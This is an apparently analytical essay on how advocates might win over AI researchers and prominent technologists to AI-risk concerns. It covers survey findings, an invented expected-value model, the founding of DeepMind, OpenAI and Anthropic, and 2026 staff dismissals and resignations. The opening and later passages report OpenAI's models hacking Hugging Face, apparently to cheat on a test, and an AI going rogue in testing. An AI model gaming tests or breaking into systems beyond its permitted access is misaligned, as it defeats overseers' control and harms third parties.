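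OpenAI's models did something close to this in 2026, when they hacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. Nobody had set out to build a system that would do so. The incident fits the sceptic's test unusually well because it involved a real prototype that got out of a controlled setting. It also weakens the claim that a misbehaving AI will get stuck and wait for a human.

The incident does not fully meet the sceptic's demand for an accident that could conceivably have cataclysmic consequences, because cheating on a test is far from trying to take control of the world. A sceptic could also say that people noticed the intrusion and dealt with it, as they do with other security failures. That is a fair description of this incident, but it is reassuring about future ones only if people keep noticing intrusions as the systems get better at hacking.

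Nobody has tested whether this kind of evidence persuades researchers more than an essay does. Field's experiment compared four pieces of writing, none of which reported an experiment in which an AI system misbehaved. An obvious next step would be to randomly assign researchers to read either a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident or a philosophical argument, and to follow both groups for several months.

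### Which researchers are receptive

Expecting general AI is the clearest sign that a researcher will accept the arguments. In Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, it is almost a precondition for concern, and O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. About 5% of researchers who thought general AI inevitable named extinction or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. But in Gates's study, researchers' expectations about general AI barely predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. Those expectations are therefore much more useful for finding researchers who already agree than for finding those who will change their minds.

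Prior exposure has a similar limitation. Researchers who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments, but *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* mentions, only as a possibility, that the conversation had a more lasting effect on those who had not. That would fit the Harvard result, where none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate of the risk. In 2022, 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so there were plenty of newcomers to approach, though there are probably fewer now.

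A researcher's field may matter too. About 88% of those in statistical inference and 70% of those in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error from rewards, accepted the alignment argument, compared with a little over 40% in computer vision and language processing. Reinforcement-learning researchers may be more sympathetic because they often see programs earn a reward in ways nobody intended. However, Gates warns readers not to trust the comparison between fields. Some of the groups had only about ten members, and the results depend on how Gates and Shermohammed sorted people. Among deep-learning researchers, 65% accepted the argument when sorted by their online profiles, but 45% did when sorted by their own descriptions.

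More successful researchers were more sympathetic. Those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), and those who rejected the arguments had published less influential work on average. If this holds up, it is encouraging for advocates who want researchers' names on a statement. But Gates examined many possible relationships without adjusting for their number, and such a search will turn up a few strong-looking results by chance. Age and whether someone worked in a university or a company made little difference.

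The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether researchers told Gates at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind about something during it. Those who said they had were much more likely to report months later that the interview had affected their beliefs (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). An advocate with time for only a few follow-up meetings could choose whom to see again by asking people at the end of the first meeting whether they had changed their mind about anything.

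Whether researchers act seems to depend less on the argument than on having a suitable problem to work on. When Gates asked researchers what it would take for them to work on alignment, those who were interested said they would need more knowledge of the subject, incentives, or a specific research question. They wanted to know what they could do with their existing skills. Gates therefore recommends that advocates offer concrete problems close to a researcher's current work, so that the researcher can add a project without changing careers.

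Nobody has compared researchers who received such a problem with researchers who did not, so the evidence is only what people said they needed. Giving researchers these problems also raises Muehlhauser's worry again, that they will treat safety problems as mere puzzles. But MIRI's problems were unusually abstract, and a researcher who tests whether a real model cheats may produce something useful without any view about extinction. An advocate would still have to explain the danger when a problem's purpose affects which solutions are worth having.

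## What is the case for approaching prominent technologists who are already worried?

Most AI researchers control little beyond their own work, so an advocate who wins one over usually gains one person's effort. A prominent technologist may control a fortune or a company, or be able to get a meeting at the White House. Some of these people have already said publicly that AI could be catastrophic. The argument for approaching them ahead of other audiences has four premises:

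- They need less persuading than other people do.
- They have money, staff, expertise or access to decision-makers.
- Other people listen to them.
- When one of them voices concern in public, colleagues can speak with less risk to themselves.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the advocate also has to change what these people do. Someone can be rich, famous and worried without an advocate's help. Most objections to the argument concern this missing step.

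### How well the premises hold up

An advocate who approaches Jaan Tallinn today doesn't have to persuade him to worry about AI, and his history gives some idea of how much effort that might save. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, in 2007 he came across an online essay predicting that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he remained a sceptic until March 2009, when he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport.

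Nobody seems to have tested directly whether worried technologists are more likely to help. An advocate could make the same request, such as funding a particular study, to worried and unworried technologists, and count the agreements and the hours spent getting them. If the worried ones agreed no more often, their worry would be of little use to an advocate. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since none of the researchers who told Gates they might work on alignment later reported doing anything new.

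It is easier to check that these people have resources. Tallinn has invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. That money helped create a supply of people who now work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Money can also buy the public's attention. ControlAI, an advocacy group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

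Technologists who have resources are not always free to use them. A founder's wealth may consist of shares that are hard to sell, and an executive answers to investors. The premise that they can use their resources would fail for anyone who needed permission from people who are not worried, so an advocate should find out what a technologist can do alone.

In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)* (2018), Tallinn says that programming gave him a "brand", which he lends to arguments that he believes but that people would otherwise ignore. His example is Huw Price, with whom he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Price had heard the arguments many times, but wrote that he began to take them seriously because someone known for being practical about software did. Price is only one listener, and hearing the arguments before may have made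 him more receptive. A better test would be to give randomly assigned groups of readers the same warning under different names.

Coxon's case suggests that fame may matter less than the premise implies. Few people outside the industry had heard of him, yet his resignation post reached a vast audience. He knew the companies from the inside and, as he told Mills, left two months before any of his equity would have vested. If his inside knowledge and personal sacrifice drew that attention, an obscure technologist who resigns may be more useful than a famous one who risks nothing.

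The premise about colleagues assumes that some people stay silent out of fear, which was certainly true once. Tallinn said in 2018 that people could by then discuss AI safety without being ostracised, but that where respectability mattered, they could mention no effect of AI stranger than unemployment. Technologists now speak much more freely. In 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had not joined the call for a six-month pause because it did not sign petitions. In July 2026 Clark and Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", a request for government help in preparing to slow AI development. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies. After Coxon resigned in September, Hubinger and Marks publicly backed him. Then Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had long expected a gradual and safe transition, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible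 loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

These people may have emboldened one another, but they had all seen the same news too. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only a week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. To tell the two explanations apart, the organisers of a future letter could collect signatures in confidence and publish them only if, say, 500 people had signed. If fear of standing alone keeps people quiet, many who refused to sign an ordinary letter would sign this one.

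If people wait for one another before speaking publicly, small differences in how many others they wait for can have large effects. Suppose that among ten worried colleagues, one will speak once one other person has, another once two have, and so on up to ten. A single public statement by an eleventh person then leads all ten to speak, one after another. But if the colleague most willing to speak waits for two people instead of one, the same statement leads nobody to speak. An advocate who sees only that all ten are silent cannot tell whether one statement would bring out all of them or none.

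### A plan instead of an argument

People who are already worried may need something to do rather than to hear the case again. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, had known about the AI-risk community since about 2005 but kept his distance. In his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, he recalls his question to its members: even if they were right, "what on earth do you want me to do about it today?"

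Several readers of Aaronson's blog had asked what would get him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. He said he had a terrible record of working on things merely because he felt he should. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson took leave from his university to work at OpenAI. Progress in AI had also changed his mind. Systems such as GPT-3 made worrying about general AI seem more like prudence than science fiction, and he admitted that he had waited until he could point to them if anyone criticised him.

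Yudkowsky had heard similar advice about Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians: nobody can pay people of that ability to work on problems that do not interest them. That may be too strong, since first-rate mathematicians do leave universities for hedge funds. But Aaronson said money was not his main consideration.

The objection affects what an advocate should bring more than whom to visit. A theorist may want a well-defined problem, and a donor may want a proposal with a budget. Company executives want assurance about their rivals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories think a company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind. A collective slowdown would therefore require a way to verify that everyone was keeping to it. An advocate with a workable verification scheme would be offering the signatories something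 they have already said they need.

However, a verification scheme takes far longer to prepare than an argument, so planning may use up all the time an advocate saves on persuasion by approaching technologists who are already worried. A plan that depends on one employer can also fail. In *Openness on OpenAI*, Aaronson writes that Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the two people who had mainly recruited him, both resigned, and that OpenAI was splitting up the team he had joined.

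### Other objections

An advocate can also take credit for something that would have happened anyway. Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team in September 2026 after many years of work on the subject. Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. Anyone who had urged either man to act just beforehand might have thought the advice had worked. Aaronson's case suggests that asking can make a difference, because he had known about the risk for some 17 years and changed his work only after people asked him directly. Advocates could learn more by listing forty worried technologists, approaching a random half of them and comparing what the two halves did over the next year. A trial this small would detect only a large effect, but the effect should be large if the argument for approaching these people is right.

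The technologist may also be worried about something other than loss of control. Aaronson described two mutually hostile communities, one concerned mainly with racial and gender bias in AI and the other with superhuman AI destroying the world. He saw the two concerns as ends of a continuum and was interested in spam, surveillance and propaganda as well as in what happens when AI surpasses people. Other technologists care about only one of these concerns. Someone who fears misuse may want to restrict who can use a powerful model, which would leave its developer free to train a more dangerous one.

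An advocate can partly avoid this problem by asking people what worries them before asking for help. Independent safety audits might appeal to people with either concern. But someone's general statement that AI is dangerous is a poor reason to put them on the list, especially since so few researchers name extinction or loss of control as their main worry.

Commercial interests are a more serious difficulty. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and they are usually the people with the most equity. At the time, both companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were preparing to go public, at valuations that could approach $2 trillion for Anthropic and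 exceed $1 trillion for OpenAI. OpenAI had paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face, but on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Nine days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) sets his words beside a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member. Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki may be sincere, since a chief scientist does not necessarily direct the lobbyists, but an advocate who persuades him has not thereby persuaded the company.

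Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was also less defiant than it looks. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked the government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, which commits none of their employers to slowing down.

In response, advocates can favour technologists who have little money at stake, such as academics and people who have left the industry. They can also ask the others to act against their own interests, such as by publicly supporting audits their employer opposes, and treat a refusal as evidence of how serious their concern is. Commercial interest also does not always conflict with restraint. A rule that binds every company hurts each one less than slowing down alone would, so a worried executive can support such a rule without giving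 up the company's competitive position.

Finally, worry may lead technologists to build AI themselves. A listener who accepts that AI will be powerful, but not that its developers may lose control of it, may decide that responsible people must build it first. Most listeners can't act on that decision, but a technologist with a fortune can start or finance a company. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but believed no rival would act as responsibly.

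Tallinn invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". When he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, he was pleased to see a company focused on safety but aware that another competitor might speed up the race. He later told Semafor that "Plan A failed".

An advocate can reduce this danger by stressing that even a careful developer could lose control of its system. Also, most technologists who have worried for years have already decided whether to build AI, so another conversation may change little. Neither point removes the risk. Hubinger, for example, still works at Anthropic even though he says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

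### An invented estimate

An example shows how much the risk of doing harm matters. All its numbers are invented except one, the 15% of Gates's researchers who said that the interview had led them to do something new at work. Let N be the number of people an advocate approaches and a the chance that each gives the advocate a hearing. Let p and q be the added chances that a hearing leads to helpful and harmful action, and let B and H be the sizes of the benefit and the harm. Then:

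expected value = N × a × (p × B − q × H)

Suppose the advocate approaches 1,000 researchers, with a = 0.3, p = 0.15, B = 1 and q = 0. The result is 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 1 = 45 units, where one unit is the good a single researcher does by acting.

Suppose the advocate instead approaches ten worried technologists, with a = 0.2 and p = 0.2. Each can do much more good or harm than a researcher can, so B = 200 and H = 500. The result is 10 × 0.2 × (0.2 × 200 − q × 500), or 80 − 1,000q.

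| Added chance of harmful action, q | Ten technologists | 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 45 |
| 3.5% | 45 | 45 |
| 5% | 30 | 45 |

The technologists are the better audience if q, the rate of harm, is 2%, and the worse one if it is 5%. Above 8%, approaching them does more harm than good. The ranking therefore depends on q, the number advocates know least about. By the usual statistical standards, they would need records of more than 200 such conversations to distinguish reliably between 2% and 5%, and there may not be 200 people of this standing to talk to. They would also have to agree on what counts as harm, since some would count Tallinn's investment in Anthropic under p and others under q.

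The other inputs are also uncertain. Gates had no control group, so the true effect on researchers is probably below 15%. Usually, fewer than 5% of the researchers Gates emailed agreed to talk, compared with 30% in the example. With a = 0.05, the researchers' total drops to 7.5, and the technologists' total stays higher until q reaches about 7%.

The formula also leaves out the advocate's time. Reaching the researchers takes about 300 conversations and reaching the technologists about two, though each of those two may take months to arrange. An advocate with time for both does not have to choose between them, provided q is below 8%.

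An expected value also doesn't show how likely the effort is to fail. Each technologist has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of hearing the advocate out and then acting helpfully because of it. If the ten decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.96¹⁰, or about two in three, so approaching them could be the right choice and still achieve nothing.

### Ways of making the approach

The advocate's choice of approach affects every probability in the formula. The main options compare roughly as follows, though the ratings are judgements, because nobody has tested the options against one another:

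| Approach | Chance of a hearing | Main strength | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private message from a stranger | Low | Cheap, and easy to refuse without embarrassment | Uses up the recipient's patience |
| Introduction by a trusted colleague | High | The recipient already trusts the messenger | The colleague softens the message |
| Closed meeting | Medium | People learn what their peers think | Concern stays private |
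| Public appeal | Low for any one person | Everyone can see who has joined | People take a public position against it |

The best evidence on private messages comes from Soares's search for people to endorse his book. When he and Yudkowsky emailed celebrities such as Barack Obama, few replied, but even a very slight connection seemed to help a great deal. In one case, a friend of theirs had been a childhood friend of a well-connected economist's son. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* reports that almost everyone they reached through links like this took the subject seriously, and most offered an endorsement. The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, an economist probably gets fewer such requests than Obama does. Soares was also relying on memory, because their record of the attempts had become chaotic.

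A draft email to Tao shows how a stranger's message can go wrong. In 2022 a member of an online forum planned to tell him that two leaders of AI research organisations wanted him to work on alignment and that the problem was urgent. Other members objected that Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's view of what was urgent. They thought the email read like orders from people who impressed its writer more than they would impress Tao, and that he might ignore it as he ignores the cranks who comment on his blog. It also linked to introductory courses, when a mathematician would want the technical problems. One member warned that every clumsy attempt would make Tao less likely to answer a better one. The writer held off after hearing that someone better placed would try.

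Another member suggested Aaronson, who had already said he might be willing, and Aaronson soon announced his move to OpenAI. Leike was much better placed than a stranger to approach Aaronson because he worked on the problem and could discuss what the job would involve. Aaronson also had a personal link to the field through Christiano, his former student. But such a colleague can make only so many requests before friends tire of them, and may leave out the most alarming part of the message to protect the friendship.

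A closed meeting suits people whose decisions depend on one another. Executives who would slow down only if their rivals did can find out whether the rivals feel the same, and can say things that would alarm investors if said in public. The weakness is that the guests may do nothing afterwards. Tallinn complained of people at AI companies "privately being concerned and then publicly trying to avoid any steps" to address the problem. The organiser can guard against this by asking guests to agree on something they will say or do openly before they leave the meeting.

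A public appeal puts more pressure on people because everyone can see who has answered. It can also fail publicly, as the 2023 call for a pause did when Anthropic and other companies that Tallinn had funded declined to sign. "Pacing the Frontier" attracted many more people from inside the industry, partly because its request was milder and OpenAI helped word it. Advocates who first negotiate the text in private will probably get more signatures, but for a weaker demand.

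## What have the people who built AI done once they were worried?

Nobody has measured how often persuading technologists to worry about AI does harm. Since 2000, those who were worried have written warnings, funded research, founded companies, left their jobs, or stayed and argued. Elon Musk has done most of these things. He warned about AI, funded safety research, co-founded OpenAI and later left its board. In March 2023 he signed the public call for a six-month pause and also registered xAI, a rival to OpenAI.

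### Warnings and research grants

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000. He traced "the onset of my unease" to meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. Kurzweil looked forward to intelligent machines. Joy had thought of them as science fiction, and it alarmed him that an inventor with Kurzweil's record expected them so soon. He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves and because, unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies needed no rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", an agreement among researchers not to pursue some kinds of knowledge.

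People argued about the essay for years, but hardly anyone gave up any of their work. In 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for four years of nanotechnology research. The law told officials to consider ethical concerns, including AI "which exceeds human capacity", and the debate Joy started may have contributed to that clause. Joy stayed at Sun until 2003 and later became a venture capitalist. His request was hard to act on, partly because a researcher who gave up a line of work alone would leave it to others, and partly because the essay gave readers who agreed with it no organisation to join and no first step to take.

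The Future of Life Institute asked for much less. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet people who had been warning about AI, and it kept journalists out. Thousands of people signed an open letter from the conference, which called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and linked to a list of research questions. Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter the previous August, gave $10 million for the research within two weeks. By July the institute had picked 37 projects from about 300 applications and awarded them about $7 million.

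This grant program is one of the clearest successes among the attempts to turn worry into work. Researchers got money and a defined problem, which is roughly what Gates's interviewees later said they would need, and they didn't have to give anything up or accept a prediction of extinction. The number of applications shows that researchers wanted the grants, though many may have applied without being worried at all. Musk's next step was much larger. In December 2015 he, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, with pledges of $1 billion.

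### Founding a company

Worry about AI played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer the following year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel through MIRI's Singularity Summit, and Thiel became an early investor. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to agree to an ethics board, but Google never published the members' names.

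Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he sent Musk an email, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, the AI lab led by Demis Hassabis. In 2017, two of OpenAI's other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create a dictatorship with AI.

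At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and the next year they founded Anthropic. They thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, 2026). Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher at Anthropic from October 2024 to about August 2026, believes the company's premise was sincere. Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes that premise as the belief that the world would be better off if the people developing general AI deeply understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them.

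OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Both groups were probably right that their rivals would keep building AI whatever they did, but each new company also became another rival for later founders to worry about.

Legg and Altman both warned in the strongest terms that AI endangered humanity, and both still went on to build it. Stressing the danger to technologists may therefore do less to stop them from building AI than advocates hope.

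### Did the warnings help start the race?

Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, is quoted in Transformer as saying that if people extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". The charge is that by telling ambitious people how powerful AI could become, advocates recruited the people who then raced to build it.

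Altman has more or less agreed. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been needling a critic, and a founder's memory of what inspired him doesn't prove what caused him to act. But the claim about DeepMind fits with its founders having met Thiel at a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute.

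The founders argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, so cautious people should be at the frontier. Bengio has talked to leaders across the major companies and found that many shared his concerns, according to Fortune (2026). But he said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. Amodei calls his version a "race to the top", in which other companies eventually adopt the leading developer's safety measures. Some at Anthropic add that if it slowed down alone, rivals who don't believe in the risk would have a better chance of winning and would attract researchers who want to work on the best models.

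Without these companies, someone else would probably have built systems like today's before very long. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But Google had largely kept LaMDA to itself, and it released a competitor about four months after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI therefore seems to have brought the commercial race forward, perhaps by a few months or a few years. The difference matters because a good deal of safety research could have been done in a few extra years but not in a few months.

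Anthropic finished training an early version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Anthropic's founders can reasonably cite this as evidence that one company's restraint achieves little. But people worried about AI had also helped found OpenAI, so the episode is little guide to what would have happened if they had founded no AI companies.

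Zarkesh's letter describes how a company's argument for being at the frontier can change once it gets there. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Over time it came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

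He credits the company with publishing valuable alignment research, setting precedents for transparency and working with politicians on regulation. More recently, it has let outside evaluators work in-house, delayed its next large training run, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. But he still finds its overall effect hard to justify. He thinks Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google, and that it helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation).

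Zarkesh also thinks that Anthropic's strategy gives it a reason to distrust its competitors. Going so fast is easier to justify if Anthropic has to stay ahead of reckless competitors than if they are fairly responsible. Employees have a similar incentive, because someone who joined out of altruism will find it painful to conclude that the work did harm. This is a reason to give less weight to Anthropic's opinion of its competitors, though it doesn't show that they are trustworthy. The same caution applies to Zarkesh, since someone who has given up a job on principle has a reason to believe that leaving was right.

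The famous cases don't show how often worried technologists respond by building AI. People in this field are famous largely because they built something, which makes the response look very common whether or not it is. To estimate the rate, an advocate would also need to know about the worried technologists who considered starting a company and didn't, and nobody has kept a list of them.

### Hinton and Bengio

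In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google after about ten years. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed it. While trying to make computers learn more like brains, he had come to suspect that existing systems already learned better than brains do. Copies of one model can each learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which people cannot do. Hinton consoled himself for his life's work with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. The founders gave a similar argument for starting their companies.

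Hinton said that Google had acted responsibly and that he was leaving so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. At 75 he was also ready to retire, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have, but leaving did let him speak more freely. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supported California's unsuccessful SB 1047 as the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Hinton later joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be built safely, as reported in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Google continued to build frontier models after he left.

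Bengio has been franker about why he changed his mind so late. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work, Bengio (2026) admits that he minimised the arguments of colleagues who thought the field was building something unsafe. He could not face the possibility of his life's work doing harm, and he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. Then "when ChatGPT came out, the cognitive dissonance became too much", and, thinking of his children and grandchildren, he decided to devote himself to reducing the risks. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened to the earlier warnings.

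Steinhardt had suggested in 2014 that researchers don't want to believe their own work could be harmful, and Bengio's account is an example. It is also discouraging for advocates, because years of argument from colleagues he respected had not been enough. The arguments may still have helped. Someone who had never heard them might have seen ChatGPT as just an impressive product, but Bengio already knew what it might imply. An advocate's arguments may therefore affect a sceptical researcher only later, when the next surprising system appears. This is speculation based on one man's memory, and plenty of researchers who knew both the arguments and ChatGPT did not change their minds.

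In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Fortune (2025) reports that it started with $30 million from philanthropic donors, including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. It aims to develop what Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, calls a "Scientist AI", trained to explain and predict without acting on goals of its own. In October 2026 he wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

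LawZero shows that a worried researcher can build AI without joining a frontier company or answering to shareholders. OpenAI's founders also began with a non-profit and a promise to be different, so LawZero's structure alone does not guarantee that it will stay different. Bengio recognises part of this problem, and told Fortune that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He has appointed a board to help decide whom to work with and how to share the results.

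### Organising inside the companies

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes many of his former colleagues as terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. They feel trapped because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. People in that position need a way to change what their employers do.

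AI researchers have more power to influence their employers than most employees do. Top researchers are scarce, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One investor in OpenAI told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people. Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised the group. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

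OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that there was a lot of debate inside the company but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. People close to the companies said that executives had also adapted as the political backlash grew, and that companies preferred to shape regulation once some of it looked inevitable. The cancelled donation is the strongest evidence of employees' influence because it was a specific decision that followed specific criticism, but the group's unpopularity with voters may have mattered too.

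Pressure from staff can also make it harder for AI companies to deal with government. Some policymakers complain that the companies oppose a proposal one month and support it the next, and a source close to the Trump administration thought researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to make a deal with the Pentagon. Advocates who want the companies to resist government pressure will be glad of that, but those who want the two sides to negotiate a slowdown may not be. Any agreement will need to satisfy the companies' top scientists as well as their chief executives.

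In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. A mass threat to resign can evidently overturn a decision at the top of a frontier company, but employees can use that power for many purposes. Here they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to hold the chief executive to account. A pending sale of employees' shares also gave them a financial reason to want stability.

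### Three dismissals and a resignation

On 1 October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on that investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. She also coined the term "pacing", which appears in the petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

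After firing three safety researchers, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

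The three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak reported being told, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its policies. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and he understood that senior people supported his work with other companies. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about a new OpenAI model that was harder to monitor.

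The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could have found real breaches of its rules by people working in ways their managers had previously accepted. Outsiders can't settle the matter while the company keeps its evidence private, which it may have legal reasons to do. Korbak and colleagues do not ask for their jobs back. They urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company, to avoid making its models any harder to monitor, and to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

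Other employees may become more cautious whichever account is right. Someone who can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator could get them fired will probably have fewer of them. An advocate who asks an employee for internal information could get that employee fired and give the company a reason to restrict everyone else's contacts. Asking employees to support a bill in public or raise a question at a staff meeting is less risky and may be just as useful.

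David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned the same week. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought no longer worked as AI became more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He thought AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He added that AI companies do not know how to do this, "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

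That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI could see this as evidence that its system worked, but Robinson's supporters could argue that the company should never have got so far with such a model.

### Staying or leaving

Bengio published his letter on 8 October, the same day as the letter from the three dismissed researchers. He asked anyone who truly prioritises safety to leave the frontier companies. He argued that chief executives had spoken about the danger for years without doing enough about it. He also argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each company's claim that it alone would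 use the technology morally. He doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

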